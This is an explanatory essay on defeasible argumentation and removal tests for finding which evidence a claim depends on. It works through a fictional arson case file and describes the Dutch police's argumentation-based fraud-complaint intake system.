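# Explaining AI conclusions with defeasible argumentation: which evidence, if removed, would change the claim

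## What is defeasible argumentation, and what does removing evidence test?

Defeasible argumentation is the study of arguments that justify accepting a conclusion for now but that further information can defeat. Nearly all argument outside mathematics works this way. An honest witness can be mistaken, and a rule of thumb that usually holds may fail in a particular case. The subject began in law and philosophy. John Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the term to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1948, and describes how artificial intelligence researchers rediscovered the idea in the early 1980s as "non-monotonic logic". A logic is non-monotonic if adding a premise can mean that a conclusion no longer follows. Deduction lacks this property. *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) gives the example of Edith, who is going to Vienna or Rome and is not going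 to Rome. It follows that she is going to Vienna, whatever else we learn about her.

Deleting information from a deductive argument can only remove conclusions, but in defeasible argumentation it can also restore them, because adding information can withdraw a conclusion. Looking at what an item of evidence supports therefore isn't enough to tell what it contributes. We can find out with a removal test, by deleting one or more items of evidence, recomputing, and checking whether the claim (the statement someone is arguing for) still stands. The claims here are mostly the conclusions of AI systems, so we might check whether a system's answer would survive without a document that looks dubious. The mechanics are easier to see in an example that doesn't involve computers.

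### A fire, two reports and an anonymous colleague

Suppose that fire has gutted a storeroom and an investigator concludes that it was arson, based on a laboratory report that debris from the room contained accelerant, a liquid that arsonists use to make a fire spread. An electrician's report of faulty wiring in the same room supports the conclusion that the fire was an accident. The file also contains a note from an anonymous colleague of the electrician, who claims that the electrician never entered the room.

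With all three items in the file, the claim of arson stands. The electrician's report would be a serious reason to doubt it, but according to the anonymous statement, the electrician never saw the wiring, so the report carries no authority and the laboratory report has no effective opposition. If the anonymous statement is removed, the laboratory report is as good as before, but the claim no longer stands, because the electrician's report counts again and nothing in the file ranks it below the laboratory's.

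An investigator asked for the evidence of arson would probably hand over the laboratory report and leave out the colleague's note, which isn't about arson. Yet the arson claim depends on the note, only because the file also contains the electrician's report. If the note alone is removed, the claim fails. If the electrician's report is removed, the claim holds with or without the note. Removing the laboratory report leaves nothing to support arson, but it doesn't establish accident, because the note still defeats the only argument for accident.

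### What an argument is made of

Computing these results requires knowing the parts of an argument and where an objection can challenge it. The usual starting point is the scheme in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) by the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. He thought the logician's division into premises and conclusion was too coarse, and replaced it with six elements. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) explains them using Toulmin's own example of Harry, who may or may not be a British subject. The right-hand column applies them to the electrician's report.

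| Element | Harry | The electrician's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | The fire was an accident |
| Grounds (Toulmin's "data") | Harry was born in Bermuda | The electrician reported faulty wiring in the room |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | If an electrician reports faulty wiring in a burnt room, the fire was generally an accident |
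| Backing | The statutes on nationality | Records of how such reports have turned out |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal | His parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American | The electrician did not inspect the wiring |

The grounds are the information the argument starts from, and the warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from the grounds to the claim. The backing shows why the warrant holds, the qualifier states how strongly the claim follows, and the rebuttal describes exceptional circumstances in which the warrant does not apply.

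Toulmin, whom Verheij quotes, separates the grounds for a claim from the absence of an exception because the two bear on the claim in different ways. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption by itself, whereas the fact that his parents were not aliens sets aside one possible objection to that presumption. The difference matters considerably for a removal test. Suppose the file also held a door log showing the electrician going in. Deleting the log would leave the presumption in favour of the electrician's report in place, because people accept such reports without checking door logs, but deleting the report would leave no argument.

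### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Most later researchers use Pollock's distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters to classify objections to a defeasible argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the reasons to the conclusion, without giving any reason to think the conclusion is false. Pollock's example has the same structure as the fire example. Someone has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, a reliable person, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater for the inference from Herbert's statement to the claim that not all swans are white. Simon expresses no view about swans and accepts that Herbert made the statement, but gives a reason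 not to infer anything from it.

In the fire case, the laboratory's argument and the electrician's argument rebut each other, since each conclusion is a reason against the other. The colleague's argument undercuts the electrician's, and this attack goes only one way because nothing in the electrician's report counts against the colleague's statement.

Toulmin's use of "rebuttal" blurs this distinction. Bex and Prakken point out in *Toulmin Argumentation Logic* (2026) that he was ambiguous about whether a rebuttal only makes the warrant inapplicable or also permits the opposite conclusion. Harry's case shows how easily the two can be confused. If his parents were aliens, the rule about Bermuda may not apply to him, and his nationality is open. If he has become a naturalised American, we are inclined to conclude that he is not a British subject. Bex and Prakken find support for the weaker reading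 in the textbook Toulmin later wrote with two co-authors, where a rebuttal is a condition that would "withdraw the authority of the warrant". They concede that several of Toulmin's examples seem to permit the opposite conclusion too. Because rebuttals do not do so in general, Bex and Prakken treat them as only making the warrant inapplicable, which makes every Toulmin rebuttal an undercutter in Pollock's terms.

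Their logic writes a defeasible argument as a single formula:

*G*₁, …, *G*ₙ so (*Q*) *C* since *W* on account of *B* except when *R*

The letters stand for grounds, qualifier, claim, warrant, backing and rebuttal. The claim of one argument can be a ground of another, and a warrant can be supported by its own argument, so arguments form chains. The electrician's argument in the table, for instance, has two steps, one from the report to the fault and one from the fault to the accident, and the colleague's statement challenges only the first. The logic covers such cases because argument *A* attacks argument *B* if the claim of *A* is the exception *R* attached to *B* or to any step within *B*. An exception does not attack an argument just by appearing in the formula. "Except when the electrician did not inspect the wiring" states only a possibility, and another argument, here the one that starts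 from the colleague's note, must establish that the inspection did not happen.

Bex and Prakken wanted to stay close to Toulmin, which limits how their logic can test evidence in two ways. First, no argument can attack a ground. Toulmin did not consider such attacks, so when Bex and Prakken translate their logic into a more general framework, they put grounds among the premises that cannot be challenged. A user who suspects that the laboratory report is a forgery cannot express that suspicion. Second, arguments with opposite claims do not attack each other. In the fire case, deleting the colleague's statement leaves no attacks, so "arson" and "accident" both stand unless somebody has written the rival conclusion into the exception. The logic is clean as an analysis of a single argument, but weighing one body of evidence against another requires more.

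The more general framework is ASPIC+, which builds arguments out of premises and rules and then works out which arguments attack which. Modgil and Prakken, in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, divide premises into axioms, which no one can attack, and ordinary premises, which are uncertain. They divide rules into strict rules, whose conclusions follow without exception, and defeasible rules, which create only a presumption. Writing −φ for the contrary of φ, they define three kinds of attack:

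- *A* undermines *B* if the conclusion of *A* is −φ and φ is an ordinary premise of *B*.
- *A* undercuts *B* if the conclusion of *A* is that some defeasible rule used in *B* does not apply.
- *A* rebuts *B* if the conclusion of *A* is −φ and *B* reaches φ, as its final conclusion or on the way there, by a defeasible rule.

Toulmin's scheme lacks the attack called undermining, though the idea is old. Van Eemeren and colleagues find it in Hart, who observed that a defendant can deny the facts behind an accusation, or admit them and plead an exception. If a clerk testifies that the laboratory report belongs to a different fire, the testimony undermines the argument for arson because it contradicts the premise that someone found accelerant in this debris.

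Whether an attack undermines or undercuts an argument can depend on how the ground is worded. In the table, the ground is "the electrician reported faulty wiring". The colleague does not deny that, so the colleague's statement undercuts the argument. If the ground were "the electrician inspected the wiring and found it faulty", the same statement would contradict it and so undermine the argument. Modgil and Prakken consider whether adding premises such as "witnesses normally speak the truth" could turn every attack into an attack on a premise. They reply that, according to some critics, such rewriting is prone to counterintuitive results, and that there is merit in modelling how people actually jump to conclusions and then argue about them.

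This choice can change the result. ASPIC+ lets the user rank arguments, and an undermining or rebutting attack fails when the attacker ranks below its target. An undercutting attack succeeds whatever the ranking. So a user who considers an anonymous note too weak to defeat a signed inspection can preserve the electrician's argument if the modeller has written the ground in the second way, but not if the modeller has written it in the first.

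### Computing what stands

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung recognized that once we know which arguments attack which, we can calculate which to accept without considering their contents. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), he defined an argumentation framework, or argument graph, as a set of arguments and a relation that records which of them attack which. A semantics is a rule that computes from such a graph which arguments to accept.

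Call the laboratory's argument *L*, the electrician's *E* and the anonymous colleague's *N*. The graph for the full file is:

arguments = {*L*, *E*, *N*}

attacks = {(*L*, *E*), (*E*, *L*), (*N*, *E*)}

An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S*, or defended by *S*, if for every attacker of the argument, some member of *S* attacks that attacker. Let *F*(*S*) be the set of all arguments that *S* defends. Dung's grounded extension is the smallest set that *F* maps to itself. In a finite graph, one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying *F* until nothing changes. Grounded semantics accepts the arguments in this set. It is the most cautious of the rules Dung proposed, because it accepts an argument only if its defence traces back to unattacked arguments.

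On the full file the calculation takes three steps.

1. *F*(∅) = {*N*}. The empty set defends only arguments without attackers. *L* and *E* attack each other, and nothing attacks *N*.
2. *F*({*N*}) = {*N*, *L*}. The only attacker of *L* is *E*, and *N* attacks *E*, so *N* defends *L*. *E* stays out, since nothing in {*N*} attacks *N*.
3. *F*({*N*, *L*}) = {*N*, *L*}. The set reproduces itself, and the calculation stops.

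The grounded extension contains *L*, and the claim of arson stands. Dung's paper opens with an example whose graph has exactly this form. Spokesmen for two warring governments each accuse the other government of blocking negotiations by refusing to recognize theirs. The first spokesman then adds that the other government is a terrorist one. This justifies his government's refusal and defeats the countercharge, so the original charge stands.

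Deleting *N* leaves the arguments {*L*, *E*} and the attacks {(*L*, *E*), (*E*, *L*)}. Both arguments have an attacker, so *F*(∅) = ∅ and the calculation stops with nothing accepted. Dung illustrates the same structure with a standard puzzle, the Nixon diamond. Nixon was a Quaker, so presumably a pacifist, but he was also a Republican, so presumably not a pacifist. A sceptical reasoner draws neither conclusion.

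Van Eemeren and colleagues give an equivalent way to compute the grounded extension, by labelling arguments. An argument is labelled "justified" once all its attackers are labelled "defeated", or if it has no attackers. It is labelled "defeated" once a justified argument attacks it. On the full file, *N* becomes justified, then *E* defeated, then *L* justified. On the reduced file, neither *E* nor *L* gets a label. Removing item 3 therefore changes the claim of arson from justified to undecided, not to defeated. A user who saw only "the claim fails without item 3" might conclude that, without item 3, the fire was an accident.

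Other semantics treat the stand-off differently. Dung's preferred extensions are the largest sets of arguments that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. The reduced graph has two, {*L*} and {*E*}. A credulous reasoner, who accepts any conclusion that holds in at least one such set, could still conclude arson after the deletion. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, argues that this is a mistake. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, it would be irrational to believe that it is while admitting that one has no better reason for believing it than for denying it. Defenders of credulous reasoning reply that agents have to act, and that doing something is often better than doing nothing. Pollock grants this for choosing between two picnic sites, but not for a doctor whose evidence is tied between two diseases, when treatment for the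 wrong one would make the patient much worse. He thinks the defenders confuse deciding what to believe with deciding what to do. That seems right for the present purpose too, because a user who removes an item wants to learn whether the remaining evidence still favours the claim, and should be able to see when it is tied.

Everything so far assumes that neither report outranks the other. If the laboratory's argument ranks higher in ASPIC+, the electrician's attack on it fails, and arson remains the conclusion with or without the colleague's statement. If the electrician's argument ranks higher, deleting the statement has a larger effect than before, because *E* now defeats *L* without being defeated in return, and accident replaces arson. The same deletion from the same three documents thus gives three different results, depending on a ranking that none of the documents contains and that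 someone had to supply. A removal test shows how the claim depends on an item only within a given model of the case.

### Deleting, discounting and believing the opposite

Suppose a user looks at the file and says, "I don't trust that anonymous note." The user could be asking for any of three calculations.

The user may want to know what would follow if the note had never been in the file. Deleting the note to find out is the removal test in the strict sense. In ASPIC+, items of evidence are premises from which arguments are built, so deleting one also deletes every argument that uses it, along with the attacks those arguments make. If only a graph of arguments and attacks is available, the user deletes whole arguments instead. *Change in Argumentation Systems* (Bisquert, Cayrol and colleagues, 2011) studies this operation.

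The user may instead want to keep the note but give it less weight. Neither of the models above handles this well. Dung's graphs contain no weights, so an argument either attacks another or does not. ASPIC+ has rankings, but undercutting attacks succeed regardless of them. Even if the note is ranked last, it disables the electrician's argument as completely as a sworn statement would, and the arson conclusion still stands. Deletion and extreme discounting therefore give opposite answers in this model, which the user would hardly expect. Models that attach numerical scores to arguments exist partly to address this problem.

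The user may instead believe that the electrician did enter the room, contrary to the note. Representing this belief means adding an argument to the file with its own grounds, such as the door log. The new argument rebuts the colleague's. If the two are equally strong, every argument in the graph has an attacker, and the grounded extension is empty. If the log outranks the note, the note's argument is defeated, and the two reports attack each other and neither is accepted. Arson is undecided in both cases, as it was after deletion.

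The agreement is specific to that example. If a user deletes the laboratory report instead, no argument about the cause of the fire is left, because the colleague's statement still disables the electrician's. A user who claims that the debris contained no accelerant needs grounds for that, such as a second laboratory's test, and can argue from them that the fire was presumably not arson. The original report is still in the file, so its argument and the new one rebut each other. If they rank equally, arson is undecided. If the second test outranks the original report, the attack on the new argument fails, and the conclusion that the fire was not arson stands. Deleting the report could not have produced that conclusion. Pandžić (2022), in *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, shows the same contrast with a table that looks red. Someone who learns that the room has red lighting loses the reason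 to think that the table is red, but gains no reason to think that it is some other colour. Learning that the table left the factory white does provide such a reason.

Showing that a source is unreliable does not show that its claim is probably false, though people often make that inference. Pollock remarks that Herbert, an incompetent ornithologist, might still have been right by accident. Similarly, an electrician's report of faulty wiring is evidence for a fault to the extent that the electrician is more likely to file it when there is a fault than when there is none. Suppose the electrician never looked, and writes "faulty" on three forms in ten out of habit. The probability of the report is then 0.3 whether the wiring is faulty or sound. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so reading the report should not change the odds one gives to a fault. The report would be evidence for sound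 wiring only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that the electrician was more likely to write "faulty" when the wiring was sound.

A witness's motive to lie is a reason to disregard their testimony, but not a reason to believe the opposite. In Modgil and Prakken's main example, someone has seen John in a London park one morning, but Jan says he met John in Amsterdam around the same time. John is then found to be a suspect in a robbery in that park, and a friend of Jan's. This discovery undercuts Jan's testimony, because the rule that witnesses usually tell the truth does not apply to witnesses with a reason to lie. It does not show that John was in London, since a loyal friend would supply the alibi whether it was true or false. The original sighting supports the claim that John was in London, and Jan's undercut testimony no longer counts against it.

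Some sources are wrong more often than they are right on a yes-or-no question, and a report from such a source supports the opposite answer. If the laboratory had swapped the labels on its positive and negative samples, its finding of accelerant would be good evidence that the debris was clean. But someone would have to show that this specific error occurred. General distrust of the laboratory justifies deleting or discounting its report, but gives no reason to think that the debris was clean.

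## How are the items that would overturn a claim found?

When a model either accepts a claim or does not, a computer can find the items on which the claim depends by running a removal test on one set of items after another. The aim is to find decisive sets. A set of items is decisive if removing all of them overturns the claim, while removing only some of them does not. This procedure finds every one:

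1. List the items that may be removed, and check that the claim stands with all of them in place.
2. Go through the sets of items in order of size: single items, then pairs, then triples, and so on.
3. Skip any set that contains a decisive set already found.
4. For every other set, delete its items, rebuild the arguments and attacks from what remains, and recompute the status of the claim.
5. If the claim no longer stands, record the set as decisive, along with the claim's new status.

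The procedure tests smaller sets first, so it tests a set only after establishing that the claim survives the removal of any smaller part of it. Every set it records is therefore minimal.

### The arson file with a witness

Suppose the arson file gains a fourth item, a neighbour's statement that she saw someone pour liquid from a can in the storeroom just before the fire. Her evidence for arson is independent of the laboratory's. Her argument and the electrician's attack each other, since one is for arson and the other for an accident, and we assume again that no argument outranks another. The search under the cautious grounded semantics runs as follows.

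| Items removed | Arguments accepted | Claim of arson |
|---|---|---|
| None | Note, laboratory, neighbour | Stands |
| Laboratory report | Note, neighbour | Stands |
| Electrician's report | Note, laboratory, neighbour | Stands |
| Anonymous note | None | Undecided |
| Neighbour's statement | Note, laboratory | Stands |
| Laboratory report and electrician's report | Note, neighbour | Stands |
| Laboratory report and neighbour's statement | Note | No argument left for it |
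| Electrician's report and neighbour's statement | Note, laboratory | Stands |

The two decisive sets are the note alone and the laboratory report together with the neighbour's statement. The procedure skips the other eight sets because each contains at least one of these two.

Testing one item at a time would have found only the note. The case for arson depends on having either the chemistry or the eyewitness, so removing just one of them does not change the conclusion. A user who saw only the single-item results might conclude that the case rests on an anonymous note and not on the chemistry or the eyewitness. The same problem arises wherever evidence is duplicated, so single-item tests are most misleading for claims with good independent support.

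A program that kept only the sets with the fewest members would make a similar mistake, because it would report only the note. "Smallest" must mean that removing only some of the set's members would not overturn the claim, however many members the set has.

The claim's new status is worth recording because accident becomes the accepted conclusion only if the note, the laboratory report and the neighbour's statement are all removed. Anyone who wants to know which items must be removed to reach the opposite conclusion has to run the search again with that conclusion as the target.

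### Removing more can restore the claim

Removing the note leaves the arson claim undecided. Removing the electrician's report as well restores the claim, because nothing then opposes the evidence from the laboratory or the neighbour. So removing a set of items can leave the claim standing even if that set contains a decisive set.

This matters for the common practice of deleting all evidence below some level of reliability. Suppose the investigator scores the note at 0.2, the electrician's report at 0.4, the neighbour at 0.7 and the laboratory at 0.9.

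| Delete everything below | Items left | Claim of arson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | All four | Stands |
| 0.3 | Electrician, neighbour, laboratory | Undecided |
| 0.5 | Neighbour, laboratory | Stands |
| 0.8 | Laboratory | Stands |
| 0.95 | None | No argument left for it |

An investigator who tried only the cut-off of 0.5 could truthfully report that the arson claim still holds when all the weak evidence is deleted. It would be wrong to infer that the claim also holds when only the weakest item is deleted. The claim does not fail at a single threshold, so results at two cut-offs do not show what happens between them.

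The same pattern rules out some shortcuts. Many fast searches for minimal sets assume that if removing some items overturns a claim, removing more will too. Such a search could delete half the file and, if the claim survives, exclude every item in that half. In the arson file, this would wrongly exclude the note, since the claim survives when the note and the electrician's report are deleted together.

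The full search takes a lot of computation for large files. Twenty items make 1,048,575 non-empty sets, though only 1,350 of these have three members or fewer. Recomputing a file under grounded semantics is quick, so a search up to size three is usually practical, but it misses larger decisive sets. A program can also reduce the computation by recording which items each conclusion rests on, as truth-maintenance systems do.

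### Necessary and sufficient explanations

A decisive set is a way to knock a claim down. A user may prefer to hear what holds it up. AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex of Utrecht University have built a general framework for answering that question. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, first restrict explanations to relevant arguments. An argument is relevant to *A* if it attacks or defends *A*, directly or through a chain of attacks, and does not attack itself. They then define two properties for an accepted argument *A*:

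- A set *S* of relevant arguments is sufficient for accepting *A* if *S* contains no internal conflict and defends both itself and *A* against every attacker.
- A relevant argument *B* is necessary for accepting *A* if every admissible set that contains *A* also contains *B*. (A set is admissible if it has no internal conflict and defends all its members.)

In the running example, *B* attacks *A*, and both *C* and *E* attack *B*. Either *C* or *E* alone is sufficient to defend *A*, so neither is necessary. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient or, on a stricter reading, if no other sufficient set has fewer members.

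Removing an item can overturn a claim even if the item is not necessary in this sense. In the arson file, deleting the note overturns the claim, but the note is not necessary for accepting the laboratory's argument, so a user who took "not necessary" to mean "safe to remove" would be mistaken. The note is unnecessary by definition because the laboratory's argument can be defended without it: the argument attacks its only attacker, the electrician's argument, and so forms an admissible set by itself. The removal test under grounded semantics is stricter, since the argument must still win without the note. Borg and Bex point out that their necessary and sufficient explanations are the same under every semantics they consider, so these explanations do not reflect the extra caution of grounded semantics.

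For rejected arguments, Borg and Bex do define necessity by removal. *B* is necessary for the rejection of *A* if deleting *B* makes *A* accepted. A set of arguments is sufficient for rejecting *A* if it contains a direct attacker of *A*, or an indirect attacker together with the arguments needed to defeat any that would interrupt its attack.

Removing an item from a sufficient explanation does not necessarily overturn the claim. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, consider treating an explanation as a set of arguments such that, if any were missing, the conclusion would not follow "through that explanation". The laboratory report and the note together explain the claim of arson. Without the laboratory report, that explanation fails, but the claim still holds because the neighbour's statement and the note provide another.

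### Explanations in terms of evidence

People usually doubt documents and testimony, not nodes in a graph, so an explanation is more useful if it lists the premises from which the arguments start. Borg and Bex use a function to extract the premises of each argument. The explanation then pairs the premises of an argument for the claim with the premises of the arguments that defend it. For the laboratory's argument, the pair is ⟨laboratory report; laboratory report, note, neighbour's statement⟩. All three items appear in the second part because the arguments based on them attack the electrician's argument.

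Examining the premises of arguments can reveal a dependence that is not apparent from the arguments as wholes. Borg and Bex give an example with two accepted arguments for a claim *u*, one from premises *r* and *s*, the other from *s* and *t*. Neither argument is necessary, since the other would still support *u*, but *s* is necessary because both use it. In the arson case, the laboratory and the neighbour might both rely on the same floor plan to identify the room. Their evidence would look independent, but a mistake in the plan would undermine both.

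A list of necessary premises still leaves out some weak points. In the same example, removing *r* and *t* together also eliminates both arguments, so the set {*r*, *t*} is decisive even though neither premise is necessary.

Borg and Bex apply these ideas to a simplified version of a system that the Netherlands Police uses for complaints about online trade fraud, such as a purchase that never arrives. The rules loosely follow the fraud article of the Dutch Criminal Code. For example, a case is presumably fraud if the buyer paid but the seller delivered nothing and gave no contact details. It is presumably not fraud if the buyer never paid.

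Borg and Bex then put every possible answer and its negation into the model, such as "the buyer paid" and "the buyer did not pay". The resulting model covers every scenario the rules allow rather than one person's complaint. It has 35 preferred extensions (maximal admissible sets of arguments), of which 10 contain an argument for fraud and 25 an argument against it. Listing these would explain very little to a member of the public. Even after Borg and Bex discard every explanation that contains a smaller one, five explanations remain for fraud and nine for its absence.

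Necessity reduces the explanation for fraud to one premise, that the buyer paid. The sufficient sets with the fewest premises are also short:

| Conclusion | Smallest sufficient sets | Necessary premises |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Buyer paid, goods arrived, goods seem fake; or buyer paid, nothing arrived, no contact details | Buyer paid |
| Not fraud | Buyer did not pay | None |

The short list includes only the sets with the fewest premises, so it omits a third route to fraud in the rules, which needs four. In that route, the buyer paid, nothing arrived, and the seller gave false contact details. The omission matters because false contact details are the first form of deception that the fraud article mentions.

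### Why this conclusion and not that one?

Asking for a contrast can also shorten an explanation. "Why is this shop fraudulent?" often means "Why is it fraudulent, given that the complaint was withdrawn?" *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (Borg and Bex, 2021) illustrates this with an adapted version of another police system, which helps identify fraudulent webshops.

In the example, a complaint about a webshop normally leads to an investigation. If there is an investigation and the shop's web address is suspicious, the shop is presumably fraudulent. Each step has an exception. The first rule does not apply if the complainant has retracted the complaint, and the second does not apply if the shop is registered with the chamber of commerce. But each exception can itself be disputed. If the police already know the owner, there is reason to believe the complaint cannot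 be retracted, and if the registration was recently withdrawn, there is reason to deny that the shop is registered. The file contains all six facts: the complaint, its retraction, the suspicious address, the registration, the known owner and the withdrawal of the registration.

The file therefore contains two ties, one about the retraction and one about the registration. Each way of settling both ties gives one preferred extension, and the shop is fraudulent in only one of the four. A credulous reasoner can call the shop fraudulent on the basis of that one extension, while grounded semantics leaves the question undecided.

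Borg and Bex call the conclusion to explain the fact, and the alternative the foil. Their method returns the arguments that explain both why the fact is accepted and why the foil is not. For example, the shop is fraudulent rather than covered by the exception for retracted complaints because the police know the owner. The exception for registered shops does not cover it because its registration was recently withdrawn. If the user does not name a foil, the method can use all the direct attackers of the fact as foils, because the graph already records which arguments conflict.

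For a credulous reasoner, a removal test would also find the items in these answers. If we delete the fact that the police know the owner, nothing opposes the retraction, and the shop is not fraudulent in any extension. Deleting the withdrawal of the registration has the same effect. Deleting the complaint or the suspicious address would also overturn the claim, but the contrastive answers omit them because they are unrelated to the exceptions.

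For the cautious reasoner, the question is instead which items must be deleted for the claim to stand. Deleting only the retraction settles one tie, but the exception for registered shops still blocks the claim. Deleting only the registration leaves the exception for retracted complaints. Deleting both removes both exceptions, and the reasoner concludes that the shop is fraudulent. Testing one item at a time fails here too, this time because either exception alone is enough to block the claim.

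### What to delete so that a rejected argument is accepted

According to Borg and Bex, Xiuyi Fan and Francesca Toni's *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* (2015) explains why an argument is rejected by identifying a set of arguments, or a set of attacks, whose removal would make it admissible. For the electrician's argument for accident, the method identifies the note. Without the note, the electrician's argument can be defended against the arguments from the laboratory and the neighbour by attacking them in return. The other option is to remove only the note's attack, which means keeping the note in the file but denying that it bears on the electrician's report.

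An admissible argument can be defended, but it may not prevail over its rivals. If the note is removed, for example, the accident explanation is only tied with arson. Whether a deletion "repairs" a rejected argument therefore depends on whether the user requires that argument to prevail or only to be defensible.

Borg and Bex object that an argument often cannot be removed on its own. In their fraud model, "the seller delivered" and "the seller did not deliver" attack each other. Deleting the second would make the first secure, but it would also remove the arguments that the parcel will never arrive, because those start from "the seller did not deliver". Step 4 of the search procedure given earlier rebuilds the graph for this reason. A deletion that looks minimal in the graph may not match any change that anyone could make to the evidence.

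Other researchers look for explanations that still hold when any arguments outside the explanation are deleted. In *Explaining Non-Acceptability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020), Zeynep Saribatur, Johannes Wallner and Stefan Woltran explain a rejection by a part of the graph in which the argument is rejected and stays rejected whatever else is restored from the full graph. In *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2021), Markus Ulbricht and Wallner define the counterpart for acceptance, called a strong explanation, as a set of arguments such that the target is accepted in every part of the graph that contains the set.

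Strong explanations narrow the search for decisive sets. In the arson file, the claim stands as long as the laboratory report and the note remain, whatever else is removed. The same is true of the neighbour's statement and the note. Any removal that overturns the claim must therefore take at least one item from each pair, which means either the note or both the laboratory report and the neighbour's statement. A search can ignore any set that does not meet this condition. Meeting it is not always enough, since the claim still stands when the note and the electrician's report are removed together.

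The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Under grounded semantics, a program can check whether one proposed deletion works in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the graph. Deciding whether any deletion of at most *k* arguments works is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may be hard. To verify a strong explanation, a program has to rule out a counterexample among all the graphs that contain it. This problem is in coNP, the class for which a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Looking for a strong explanation below a given size combines the two searches, and Ulbricht and Wallner show that strong explanations raise the complexity to a higher level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes above NP and coNP.

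### Could information still to come change the answer?

So far we have assumed that the case file is complete and asked which items, if removed, would change the conclusion. An investigator in the middle of a case wants to know whether missing evidence could change the conclusion and, if so, what to look for. In *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2023) treat the first question as the problem of stability and the second as the problem of relevance.

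Every argument and attack in the graph is marked as certain or uncertain. A completion settles each uncertain element as present or absent, which leaves an ordinary graph. An argument is stable if it has the same status in every completion. If it is not yet stable, adding or removing an uncertain element is relevant when that change belongs to a minimal set of such changes that would make the argument stable with the desired status. A simpler test works for adding a single uncertain argument, which is relevant if, under some way of settling all the other uncertain elements, the argument being assessed has the desired status with the addition but not without it.

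Suppose that the arson file contains only the laboratory report and the electrician's report, and that the investigator could still interview the electrician's colleague and the neighbour. The file has four possible completions, depending on which of these two people give evidence. The claim of arson stands in the two where the colleague gives evidence and is undecided in the other two. It is therefore not stable, and only the colleague's interview is relevant. The neighbour cannot break the tie because, in a model without weights, two arguments for arson do no better against the electrician's than one. Models with graded strengths can give a different answer.

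An item's relevance depends on which other items are still in doubt. For example, the neighbour's statement becomes relevant if the investigator also doubts that the laboratory report is authentic. If the colleague confirmed the note and the report turned out to be a forgery, the neighbour's statement would decide whether the claim of arson stands.

The calculation is the same whether an uncertain item has yet to arrive or is already in the file but doubted. If a user marks the items they doubt as uncertain and treats the rest as certain, a claim that stands is stable exactly when no deletion of doubted items would overturn it. The relevant items are the doubted ones that could make a difference. The complexity results of Odekerken, Borg and Bex therefore also indicate how hard it is to test removals exhaustively. The table gives their results for deciding whether an argument is accepted.

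| Semantics | Is it accepted in one complete graph? | Is it accepted in every completion? | Is a given addition or removal relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred, accepted in some extension | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Preferred, accepted in every extension | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and the classes with subscripts are higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Under grounded semantics, computing one answer is easy, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can decide in every case whether that answer is robust. Preferred semantics are harder still, which is a practical reason to use grounded semantics.

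These results apply to graphs whose arguments can be added or removed independently, but arguments built from evidence may not be independent, because several can rely on the same document. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) compares definitions based on such graphs with definitions based on premises and rules, and concludes that the latter suit rule-based reasoning better. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues) develops ways to compute stability and relevance for ASPIC+.

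### The Dutch police's fraud intake

The Dutch police receive tens of thousands of complaints about online trade fraud every year. The old web form left out so much information that analysts often had to contact the complainant again. Odekerken gives the example of Ann, who has waited three months for a product. An officer cannot tell whether she should file a complaint until she says whether she paid. If she did not pay, she is certainly not a victim of fraud, and the officer has no reason to ask her anything else.

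The police launched an online system in September 2019 that works in the same way. The complainant describes what happened in free text, and the system uses hand-written text patterns to extract observations, such as "the complainant paid". The complainant can correct these observations. The system builds arguments from them and checks whether the advice is stable, meaning that no further answer could change it. If it is not, the system asks the highest-priority relevant question and repeats the process. Once the advice is stable, the system stops and tells the complainant whether to file.

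The model has only 43 rules and 15 statements that the system can ask about, each of which can be true, false or unknown. The rules allow 126 arguments, but the complainant's answers can combine in 5,443,200 ways, so the system uses a fast approximate algorithm instead of checking them all. In a test on 160,000 sampled states of the file, the algorithm took 1.7 milliseconds on average. Odekerken proves that it is sound, meaning that it does not declare advice stable when it isn't, but it is complete only under certain conditions. When those conditions fail, the system may ask a question whose answer cannot change the advice. A similar approximation selects the relevant questions. Odekerken says that it works well for the fraud rules, but did not test its accuracy on other sets of rules.

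By 2024, people had used the system more than 300,000 times. Analysts reviewed the submitted complaints, typically without relying on the system's advice, and agreed with the system in around 85% of cases. They sometimes disagreed because they decided later and knew more, for instance that the police had since classified the shop as fraudulent. Stability covers only the information that the modeller anticipated. A later discovery about the shop was not among the answers the complainant could give, so advice that was stable in the model could still be wrong.

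When the system advises someone not to file a complaint, it also gives a reason. The developers computed the smallest sets of answers that make this advice stable, meaning that nothing else the complainant adds could change it, as with a strong explanation. They wrote a plain-language explanation for each set, and the system returns the first explanation whose set matches the complaint. But a complaint can match more than one set, so a complainant who corrected the answer mentioned in the explanation might still get the same advice.

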